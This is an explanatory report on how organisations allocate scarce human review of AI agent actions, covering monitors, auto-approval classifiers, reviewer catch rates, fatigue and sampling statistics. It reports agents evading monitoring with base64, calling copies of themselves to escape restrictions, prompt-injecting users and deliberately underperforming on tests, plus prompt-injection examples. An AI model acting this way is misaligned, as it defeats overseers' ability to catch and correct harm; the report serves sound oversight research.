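# Allocating scarce human review of AI agent actions with change-point triggers

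## More agent actions than people can review

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by operating other software. It runs a command, looks at the result, chooses the next step and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. An *action* is a step that affects something outside the agent, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including its inputs, actions and results.

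Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so organisations have people check some of what their agents do. A *review* is a person's examination of one action or trajectory, ending in a judgment of harmful or acceptable. People can review only a small part of what agents do, so somebody has to choose which part. One could choose at random, or use change-point triggers, which are statistical methods, many of them from factory quality control, for detecting a shift in how the agents behave or in what they work on. People then look more closely after a shift. Triggers are attractive because reviewing an agent that has done the same job well for a month seems a poor use of time. Whether they help depends on how many harms come with a visible shift and how many false alarms reviewers have to handle.

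### Why the actions outnumber the reviewers

Coding agents read code repositories, run commands and operate development tools. People used to do these tasks directly, as OpenAI (2026) points out in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, an account of how the company governs its own coding agent. The person doing each step would often notice when something looked wrong. With an agent, one request can set off hundreds of steps, and many agents can run at once, including at night. A step may take the agent seconds, but to judge it, a reviewer has to work out what the user asked for, what the agent had seen by then, and what the step changed.

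Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, attributes the new risk to agents acting directly on their environment. A chatbot's bad answer does damage mostly when somebody relies on it, but once an agent makes a bad payment, the money has already left the account.

Suppose an organisation runs 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, 100,000 in total, and its staff can review 500 of them. The *review budget*, the share of actions that people have time to review, is *b* = 500/100,000 = 0.5%. If each review takes five minutes, 500 reviews take about 42 hours, or a day's work for six people. Reviewing every action would take roughly 1,200 people, six for every agent.

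The organisation also has an *automated monitor*, a program (often another AI model) that scores every action and puts a mark, called a *flag*, on any action with a high enough score. On a normal day the monitor flags 1% of actions, or 1,000, which is already twice as many as people can read.

Suppose finally that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, or ten a day. Even if the monitor flags all ten, the other 990 flagged actions are acceptable. Reviewers who picked 500 of the 1,000 flagged actions at random would see five of the ten on average, and they would not recognise every harmful action they saw. The organisation could raise the monitor's threshold until only 500 flags remained, but then any harmful action with a middling score would no longer be flagged. In practice, the organisation would also have to estimate the number of harmful actions, mostly from the same scarce reviews.

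### Approval before an action, review after it

The most direct way to keep a person in charge is to make the agent ask first. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can access the network. It can act freely inside the sandbox but needs the user's approval to do anything outside it. The user can approve a single action or every action of the same type for the rest of the session.

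*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. At the same rate, the imaginary fleet would stop for human approval 7,200 times a day, over fourteen times its review budget.

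People who face that many requests find ways around them. Some of OpenAI's users turned the sandbox off. Others wrote standing permissions that covered nearly anything. A sizable minority, for example, allowed every command beginning with "python", and a Python command can do almost anything. Others kept approving requests without fully understanding them, because they were tired or lacked expertise. In all of these cases, the approval step still formally exists, but very little review takes place.

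OpenAI responded with Auto-review, which puts a second AI agent in the user's place at the sandbox boundary. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At three interruptions per 10,000 actions, the fleet would produce 30 a day, which people could manage easily.

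It is harder to say how much Auto-review improves safety. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial cases because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's real traffic. It denied 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent did something like weaken a security setting or permanently delete data. It also denied 99.3% of cases in the main categories of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. These are good figures, but artificial cases may be easier or harder than real ones, and people and programs probing the system found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The 99.1% approval rate on real requests is even weaker evidence of safety. Users had already approved these requests, some of them presumably without much thought, so the rate measures convenience.

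Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, and 9,280 of the 10,000 actions never produced one. Better judgment of those requests would still leave the other actions unexamined. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, and they call for other kinds of monitoring to address this.

Reviewing actions afterwards fills part of the gap. It interrupts nobody, can cover any action, and lets the reviewer see the whole trajectory, including the outcome, but it needs good records. OpenAI notes that ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's logs add the user's request, the approval decisions and each tool's results. When a security alert comes in, an AI triage agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team, which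 separates expected behaviour and honest mistakes from anything that needs escalation.

Reviewing an action after it happens cannot prevent it. How much that matters depends largely on whether somebody can undo the action. Partnership on AI counts payments, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox or test environment as reversible. Reviewing a reversible action late may do almost no harm. Reviewing an irreversible one helps by stopping the next. Speed therefore still matters after an irreversible action, because if the fleet works around the clock, it takes about 2,100 more actions in half an hour, roughly ten per agent.

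It makes sense to require human approval only for the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo, and to leave the rest for later review. The agents' requests determine how much approval work reviewers have, so the problem of allocating human review arises mostly in later review, when the organisation can choose which actions to check.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents on a far larger scale than the imaginary fleet's. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. The monitor received everything an agent had seen and done, along with the agent's written reasoning. Over about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, went unmonitored. About 1,000 conversations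 went to people, with a target of 30 minutes for the more severe ones.

If "tens of millions" means only twenty million, that is over 130,000 trajectories a day, of which people saw about seven by this route, or one in 20,000. The fleet's reviewers, who can look at one action in 200, are well staffed by comparison, even allowing for the many actions in each trajectory. An uncovered share of 0.1% would be 20,000 trajectories, so the part that no monitor read could have been many times larger than the part that people read.

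The monitor found that agents had got around monitoring by encoding commands in base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Agents had also called other versions of themselves to escape restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and aimed prompt injections at their own users. In one case, an agent's replies included an instruction to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed most of this behavior to agents being too eager to finish the task, and had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

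The 1,000 conversations are those that the monitor scored high. They include some false positives and leave out any harmful trajectory that the monitor scored as harmless, so they aren't a count of everything that went wrong. OpenAI did have one outside check on the monitor, which had caught every case that employees reported on their own. That is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, and they could easily miss a harm subtle enough to get past the monitor.

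OpenAI has since described a longer chain in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October. Four automated layers come before the human response: activation probes (small classifiers applied to a model's internal state), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Each layer can reduce the work left for people, but they may never see a harm that an early layer misses. The company also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

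### Flags, alarms and changes

A flag concerns a single action, but the methods below deal with streams of actions, and describing them requires a few more terms. One bad day in the fleet can illustrate these terms.

On Tuesday morning the organisation gives 20 of its agents a new tool for issuing refunds. This is a *context shift*, a change in what an agent works with or where it works. New users, new tasks and a new model version are also context shifts. At two in the afternoon the 20 agents start to misread a field in the order form, and the share of their actions that the monitor flags rises from 1% to 3%. Two o'clock is the *change point*, the moment when the statistical behaviour of a stream of observations changes. One of the flagged actions is a $900 refund to a customer who had paid $90.

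By four o'clock the 20 agents have collected about 25 flags since the change, instead of the usual 8. A detector that compares the stream with its usual behaviour now raises an *alarm*, a signal that the stream has changed. The alarm gives people a reason to look at these agents, but it doesn't identify the $900 refund or any other action as the cause. A *trigger* is a rule that turns an alarm or a context shift into more human review. The organisation's rule might be to review 100 extra actions by the affected agents over the following day.

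Context shifts and change points are easy to confuse, and a scheme that confuses them will go wrong. The organisation can know about a context shift from its own records, often in advance, but it has to infer a change point from noisy data, always somewhat late. Either can happen without the other. The refund tool might have worked perfectly, or the agents' behaviour might have changed without a new tool because somebody planted instructions on a web page they consult. A trigger tied to the context shift would have started the extra reviews on Tuesday morning, before the first bad refund, but it would have used the same 100 reviews if the tool had been fine.

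### What a scheme trades off

A scheme for allocating limited human review must balance three quantities. The first is harm caught, the share of harmful actions that reviewers see and recognise. An operator may want to weight harms by severity, since one deleted customer database matters more than a dozen badly worded emails.

Time to catch is the delay between the first harmful action of a given kind and the first one that a reviewer recognises. It matters most for faults that repeat. The refund error costs more every hour, while a single mistaken deletion does the same damage whenever a reviewer finds it, unless a backup is about to expire.

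Wasted review time is the hardest of the three to define. A review is wasted when it would have done more good elsewhere, and the clearest case is a batch of reviews that follows a false alarm. A review that finds nothing wrong is not necessarily wasted. The fleet has ten harmful actions and 500 reviews a day, so at least 490 reviews would find nothing wrong even under a perfect scheme. Some of those are still useful because the organisation learns from them how common harm is.

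Improving one of these usually makes another worse. A more sensitive detector shortens the time to catch harm but raises more false alarms. Reviewing only flagged actions may catch more harm today, but any kind of harm the monitor misses can then continue for months.

There are four basic ways to pick the actions:

- At random. Every action has the same chance of review, and nobody needs a theory of what harm looks like. Most of these reviews find nothing, because harm is rare.
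- By stakes. Reviewers look first at payments, deletions, outgoing messages and whatever else would do the most damage if it went wrong. Harm that builds up through many small steps can escape them.
- By score. Reviewers take the actions that the monitor scores highest, which in the fleet means the top 500 of the 1,000 flagged. They inherit the monitor's blind spots.
- After a change. An alarm or a context shift directs reviewers to the affected agents. This does little about an agent that has been doing harm at a steady rate since its first day, because the harm is already part of what counts as normal.

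An organisation can mix all four, but they draw on the same 500 reviews. If the refund agents get 100 extra reviews on Wednesday, 400 remain for everything else.

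## How much a human reviewer catches

The fleet's reviewers see about five harmful actions each day and will recognise only some of them. The *reviewer catch rate* is the probability that a reviewer who sees a harmful action judges it to be harmful. Published measurements of people doing comparable work range from about 14% to 88%. Differences between the tasks explain some of that spread, but much of it seems to depend on how many items people review and how few of those are harmful.

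### The Claude Code permission experiment

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it normally asked its user to approve each risky command. Anthropic then switched most subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that judges each command) approves or blocks commands in the user's place, much as OpenAI's Auto-review does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons, mainly the results of an experiment.

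A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

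Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. So both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, people caught 6, about 5%. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that human reviewers may not reliably find what an automated monitor misses, perhaps because the same commands are hard for both.

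People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one swapped command, so these rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap. Testers who click through prompts quickly also reach 50 sooner. Part of the drop may therefore come from which testers got that far, though it is hard to explain the whole threefold drop this way.

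Ordinary users of Claude Code behave similarly. They reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. These figures don't measure how much harm people catch, because most commands are routine and even a careful user would approve them, while people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently. But the figures do suggest that people who approve commands with little scrutiny will still read and object to larger, less frequent requests.

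### How far the 13.6% applies

The test setup probably lowered the human catch rate, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and little reason to worry about a deleted folder in a stranger's test environment. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which probably raised the rate. By contrast, a $900 refund to a customer who paid $90 looks like any other refund until somebody opens the order.

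Anthropic was also testing a product that it was about to make the default. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts the basic finding about fatigue, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about prompt injection. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote there that the switch is "arguably a regression" for a user who approves every action carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

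The largest difference between the experiment and the fleet is that the testers were approving actions while trying to get their own coding work done, so each prompt interrupted them. A dedicated reviewer has no other task, can read the whole trajectory, and sees what the action did. That person ought to do much better than 13.6%, though the experiment doesn't show how much better.

Approval prompts also tend to give reviewers poor evidence of what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving without reading after many prompts, may be a reasonable response to prompts that don't contain enough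 information to judge the action.

People do much better in some other studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The rate varied widely by action. Of these participants, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport. Some participants probably approved actions out of indifference rather than by mistake, since few people mind an unnecessary phone call.

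In Yan's study, removing prompts did not by itself produce better judgments, at least in a session of about eleven minutes. Participants who first wrote standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40% for those who saw everything. Selection explains some of this difference, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw a prompt about it.

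### Rare targets, long shifts and unreliable alarms

Harmful actions are much rarer for the fleet's reviewers than seven in 18. About 1% of the fleet's flagged actions and 0.01% of all its actions are harmful. Psychologists have known for two decades that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that started this line of work, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays held one and 30% when 1% did.

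Experts miss more targets at their own jobs when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers made up about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists.

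The comparison is imperfect because the second reading took place in a laboratory and everyone knew it was a study. If anything, that should have made people less careful, yet they did better. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report something. That habit is sensible in daily life but bad for screening. A reviewer who read only randomly chosen actions from the fleet, at 83 a day, would encounter a harmful one about every 120 working days, far less often than targets appeared in any experiment here.

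People watching for occasional signals also detect fewer of them after the first half hour, as the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a phone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Scheduling reviewers in shifts is therefore better than reminding them to stay alert.

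Researchers still disagree about what declines. Tired people may lose the ability to tell a signal from background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate find good evidence for growing reluctance and think some of the apparent loss of ability comes from how researchers measured it, though they don't rule out a real loss. An organisation can counter reluctance by telling reviewers to escalate doubtful cases and accepting more false reports, but that doesn't help a reviewer who can no longer see the problem. These findings may not fully apply to reviewing an agent's log, because many vigilance tasks use brief signals that disappear, while a log stays on the screen. The rarity effect, by contrast, appears even when people can look for as long as they like.

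Most flags are wrong, which makes the reviewer's job harder. The closest parallel is medical software that interrupts doctors with reminders and warnings. Studies have found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 clinicians through more than a million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening tests. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

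The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and six newly launched reminders showed no steady decline over the months. Uninformative alerts seem to have done more damage than workload or familiarity, although this was a comparison between clinicians, and overriding a reminder is often the correct decision. The evidence from hospital alarms is more mixed. A study led by Christopher Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that nurses' response times rose 15% with each hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Yet Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that, in the same study, alarms needing no action in the previous two hours had no effect. The nurses reached alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and others in 10.4, so they were evidently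 prioritizing alarms themselves.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use these findings to argue more broadly, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can follow, and asks for approval at moments that suit its own work. People start approving out of habit. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill needed to notice mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails.

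Mitchell and colleagues add that training could create a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, confident summaries, which make careless approval easier. They present this loop as a possibility, and it remains the most speculative part of the argument. The part about routine has better support. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some of them treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), also based on interviews, found that how closely practitioners watched agents depended on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue.

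The best defense of human reviewers is that they fail because they get bad evidence, and that better tools will fix this. Suppose a user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so no reviewer could see the problem from the approval request alone.

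In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the evidence shown to 80 volunteers affected their approval decisions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four interfaces. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the command reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth interface presented the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. With it, people approved 24.2% of the harmful requests, so the catch rate rose from 45% with the ordinary prompt to about 76%. Most of the gain came from adding information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 points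 better to 4 points worse.

That is a large improvement from design alone, and it is evidence that people can do this work. But the sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were harmful, so the participants were fresh and had good reason to stay suspicious. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tools help but argue that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session, which seems right on present evidence. Their argument mainly concerns users who approve their own agents' actions. A separate review team avoids some of the problem because its members gain nothing from approving an action, but boredom and the rarity of harmful actions affect it even more.

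### Measuring a team's own catch rate

The published figures differ too much for an organisation to borrow one.

| Study | Task | Share harmful | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts during coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ordinary approval prompts | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same requests, evidence organised | 50% | 76% |
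| Yan | Approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Evans and colleagues | Mammograms in the clinic | About 1% | 70% |
| Evans and colleagues | Same mammograms, laboratory | 50% | 88% |

An organisation can use the method of Evans and colleagues, planting items known to be harmful in the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real luggage. The software notifies screeners as soon as they spot one and keeps a score. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

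For the fleet, the first step is to build a set of test items from past incidents and from ordinary trajectories altered to include a harm. Two people who don't review the queue should agree that each item is harmful. The items need to cover the kinds of harm the organisation worries about, including dull ones like the mistaken refund. They also need to look real, with plausible names and complete logs, and catching one must not set off a real incident response. In the mammogram study, the radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

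Planting five harmful items a day among 500 reviews would use 1% of the review budget and give the organisation 100 results in four working weeks. If reviewers caught 60 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Planting many more would give an answer sooner, but harm would no longer be rare in the queue, so the measured catch rate would be too high.

For each planted item, the organisation should record the type of harm, the hour of the shift, the length of the queue, and how many reviews the person had already done that day. It should randomise when each item appears, so that the late items don't all go to the fastest reviewers. With 25 items in each of four time bands, each band's catch rate is uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way, so it would take several months to confirm a fall like the one among Claude Code's testers, from 17% to 5%. The organisation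 should also plant harmless items or audit ordinary escalations, because a reviewer who calls everything harmful would have a perfect catch rate.

Planting items can change how people review. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, raised detection in the real ones. When students had two letters to find, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. A team that plants only bad refunds may get better at catching bad refunds and mistake this for general skill. Planting has other weaknesses as a way to improve performance, and is more clearly useful for measuring it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise sensitivity above what a second reader achieved. *Individual differences predict low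 prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of common targets in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues also produced more false alarms.

The scores also record individual employees' failures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed item to prompt a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that employers could use the same data to rate performance. Reviewers who expect to be rated this way will put their effort into spotting the planted items.

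### The effective review budget

Once the organisation has a catch rate, *r*, it can correct its review budget, *b*. The *effective review budget* is *b* × *r*, the equivalent share of actions reviewed without error. The fleet's *b* is 0.5%. The two columns below use the catch rate from the Claude Code experiment and a rate of 80%, which is optimistic but possible for rested reviewers with good evidence. As before, the monitor is assumed to flag all ten harmful actions.

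| | *r* = 13.6% | *r* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Effective review budget | 0.068% | 0.4% |
| Equivalent perfect reviews a day | 68 | 400 |
| Harms caught, 500 random picks from the flagged actions | 0.68 a day | 4 a day |
| Harms caught, 500 random picks from all actions | One in 147 days | One in 25 days |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the fleet would need about 2,900 reviews a day to match the second column. At five minutes each, those reviews would take 245 hours a day instead of 42, so hiring more reviewers is an expensive way to make up for inattentive review.

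A higher catch rate, however, is not always worth the extra time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the organised evidence. At those speeds, a reviewer would catch about 50 harmful requests an hour with the quick method and about 41 with the slow one, because the quick reviewer gets through about twice as many requests. For approvals, where every request needs an answer, the slow method is plainly better. For later review of a backlog too large to finish, the quick method might catch more, as long as people could keep up the pace. But a quick reviewer would also mark about 61 harmful requests an hour as acceptable, compared with 13 for a slow one, and those mistakes would go into the records the organisation uses to estimate how common harm is. The quick method would also be a bad choice for the few actions with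 stakes high enough to justify a slow look at each one.

It is doubtful that reviewers can keep up this pace. Six reviewers share the fleet's 500 daily reviews, about 83 each. If they tired as sharply as Claude Code's testers, they would catch 17% of harmful actions in their first 50 reviews and 5% after that. The last 33 reviews would take 40% of each reviewer's day but account for only 16% of the harmful actions they caught. Cutting everyone to 50 reviews would free nearly three hours of each reviewer's day. It would lower the nominal budget from 0.5% to 0.3%, but the effective budget would only fall from 0.061% to 0.051%.

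## What random sampling finds, and how long it takes

The simplest way to use the fleet's 500 daily reviews is *uniform random sampling*, which gives every action the same 0.5% chance of review. It is easy to run, and an organisation can calculate in advance how well it will work, so anyone proposing a more complex scheme should show that it works better.

### The case for a lottery

If reviewers who catch a fraction *r* of harmful actions check *n* random actions and find *k* harmful ones, then *k*/(*n* × *r*) estimates the harm rate. As long as reviewers never flag harmless actions, the estimate is right on average, whatever the agents are doing wrong. Counts of reported incidents lack this property because they depend on who noticed and who bothered to report. Guidance from drug regulators likewise advises companies against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors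 and patients send in, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The image-sharing company Pinterest samples its content every day to measure how often users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that these measurements correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

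Random sampling doesn't depend on assumptions about what harm looks like, so it picks up unforeseen kinds of harm in proportion to how often they happen and can reveal what the monitor misses. But it is slow. If the monitor missed one harmful action a day, even perfect reviewers would find one of those misses only about every 200 days.

Random sampling is also unpredictable. An agent or attacker that learns the monitor's threshold can stay just below it, but neither can avoid a random draw made after the action. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A later review of ordinary work gives them no test to recognise. Sampling is a weak deterrent, though, because any single harmful action has a 99.5% chance of escaping review. It also covers only actions in the organisation's logs, so an agent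 running on an unmonitored laptop has no chance of being selected.

### The wait for the first find

Suppose people review *m* random actions a day and a share *p* of all actions is harmful. With a catch rate of *r*, each review has a chance *p* × *r* of finding harm, and a day's reviews produce *m* × *p* × *r* finds on average. The average wait for the first find is the inverse of that:

wait in days = 1/(*m* × *p* × *r*)

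With perfect reviewers, 500 reviews a day and the fleet's usual harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the average wait to find a harmful action is 1/(500 × 0.0001) = 20 days. If a bad update raises the whole fleet's rate to 1 in 1,000, the average wait drops to 2 days. If instead only one agent goes wrong, and 1 in 100 of its actions is harmful, the lottery picks an average of 2.5 of that agent's 500 daily actions, so the average wait to find a harmful one is 1/(2.5 × 0.01) = 40 days.

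| What happens | Harmful actions a day | Wait, perfect reviewers | Wait, 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate, 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 20 days | 147 days |
| Whole fleet rises to 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 days | 15 days |
| One agent rises to 1 in 100 | 5 from that agent | 40 days | 294 days |

Although the waits differ a great deal, in every row about 200 harmful actions take place by the time a perfect reviewer finds one. That number is one divided by the review budget, whatever the harm rate. With imperfect reviewers it is one divided by the effective review budget, or about 1,470 at a catch rate of 13.6%. If each harm were a refund $810 too large, like Tuesday's, the organisation would have overpaid about $162,000 by the time a perfect reviewer found the first. Random sampling may be good enough for badly worded emails, but it is close to useless for harms where the first instance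 is already a disaster.

These are averages, and the actual wait varies widely by chance. When the average wait is 20 days, half of all first finds come within 14 days, but one in 20 takes more than 60 days.

### What a run of clean reviews proves

An organisation that has found nothing for a month will want to know how safe that makes it. Assume perfect reviewers again. If the harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random reviews all come back clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the organisation can rule out any rate that would have produced one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

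(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* clean reviews, then, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever a colleague claimed a complication rate of zero.

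If reviewers find no harmful actions in a day's 500 reviews, the upper bound on the fleet's harmful-action rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which would still allow 600 harmful actions a day. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, the organisation needs 30,000 reviews with no harmful actions, which would take 60 days. Certifying each agent separately is impractical, because at 2.5 reviews a day it would take 120 days to show that one agent's rate is below 1 in 100, and about 33 years to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

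Even 60 days is optimistic, because every review has to come back clean. A fleet whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail this test 19 times out of 20, and one that is ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Reviewers also miss some problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising side effects in medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before interpreting a report of none. Dividing the fleet's bound by the reviewers' catch rate, *r*, corrects for missed problems and gives 3/(*n* × *r*). Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 then takes 75 days at a catch rate of 80%, and 441 days at 13.6%.

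A claim of "0% harmful" means very little on its own. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which looked at how AI developers report such zeros, argues that readers need the number of trials, how the developer chose them and the definition of an error. Readers also need to know that the system stayed the same. If the organisation installs a new model on day 30, half of its 60 days of evidence is about the old one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical bounds on what agents can do over many attempts, warns that such bounds rest on assumptions that audits don't test.

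People sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the bound as an estimate. An upper bound of 600 harmful actions after one clean day is not a reason to hire enough staff to handle 600. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point about medical decisions, where a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in further calculations. Its remedy is to combine the clean run with whatever else is known about the risk.

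Kaur offers a way to do that, which is to divide the probability of a result if the harm rate is high by its probability if the rate is normal. The ratio is the factor by which the result should change the odds that the rate is high. If the fleet's rate is either 1 in 1,000 or the usual 1 in 10,000, a clean day of 500 reviews multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.64, and a clean week multiplies them by about 0.04, which is strong reassurance. A day with one find multiplies them by 6.4, which is a good reason to look harder but doesn't prove a change, since reviews at the usual rate turn up a find every 20 days on average.

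A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates this for a set of 520 test prompts. If the two possible harm rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the failure is stronger evidence, and a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. It is similarly hard to rule out that a single agent has gone wrong, because so few reviews reach it. Each clean day multiplies the odds that it has gone wrong by 0.975, so halving them takes four weeks.

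### Strata and weights

About 495 of the fleet's 500 random reviews go to actions that the monitor didn't flag. An organisation can shift reviews towards riskier actions and still get an unbiased estimate, provided it knows every action's chance of being selected.

*Stratified sampling* divides the actions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Each agent could be its own stratum. Under simple random sampling, about 16 of the 200 agents get no review on a given day, and a quota of two or three reviews per agent would prevent that. But the 40-day wait to find the lone bad agent would stay the same, because that agent would still get the same share of the reviews.

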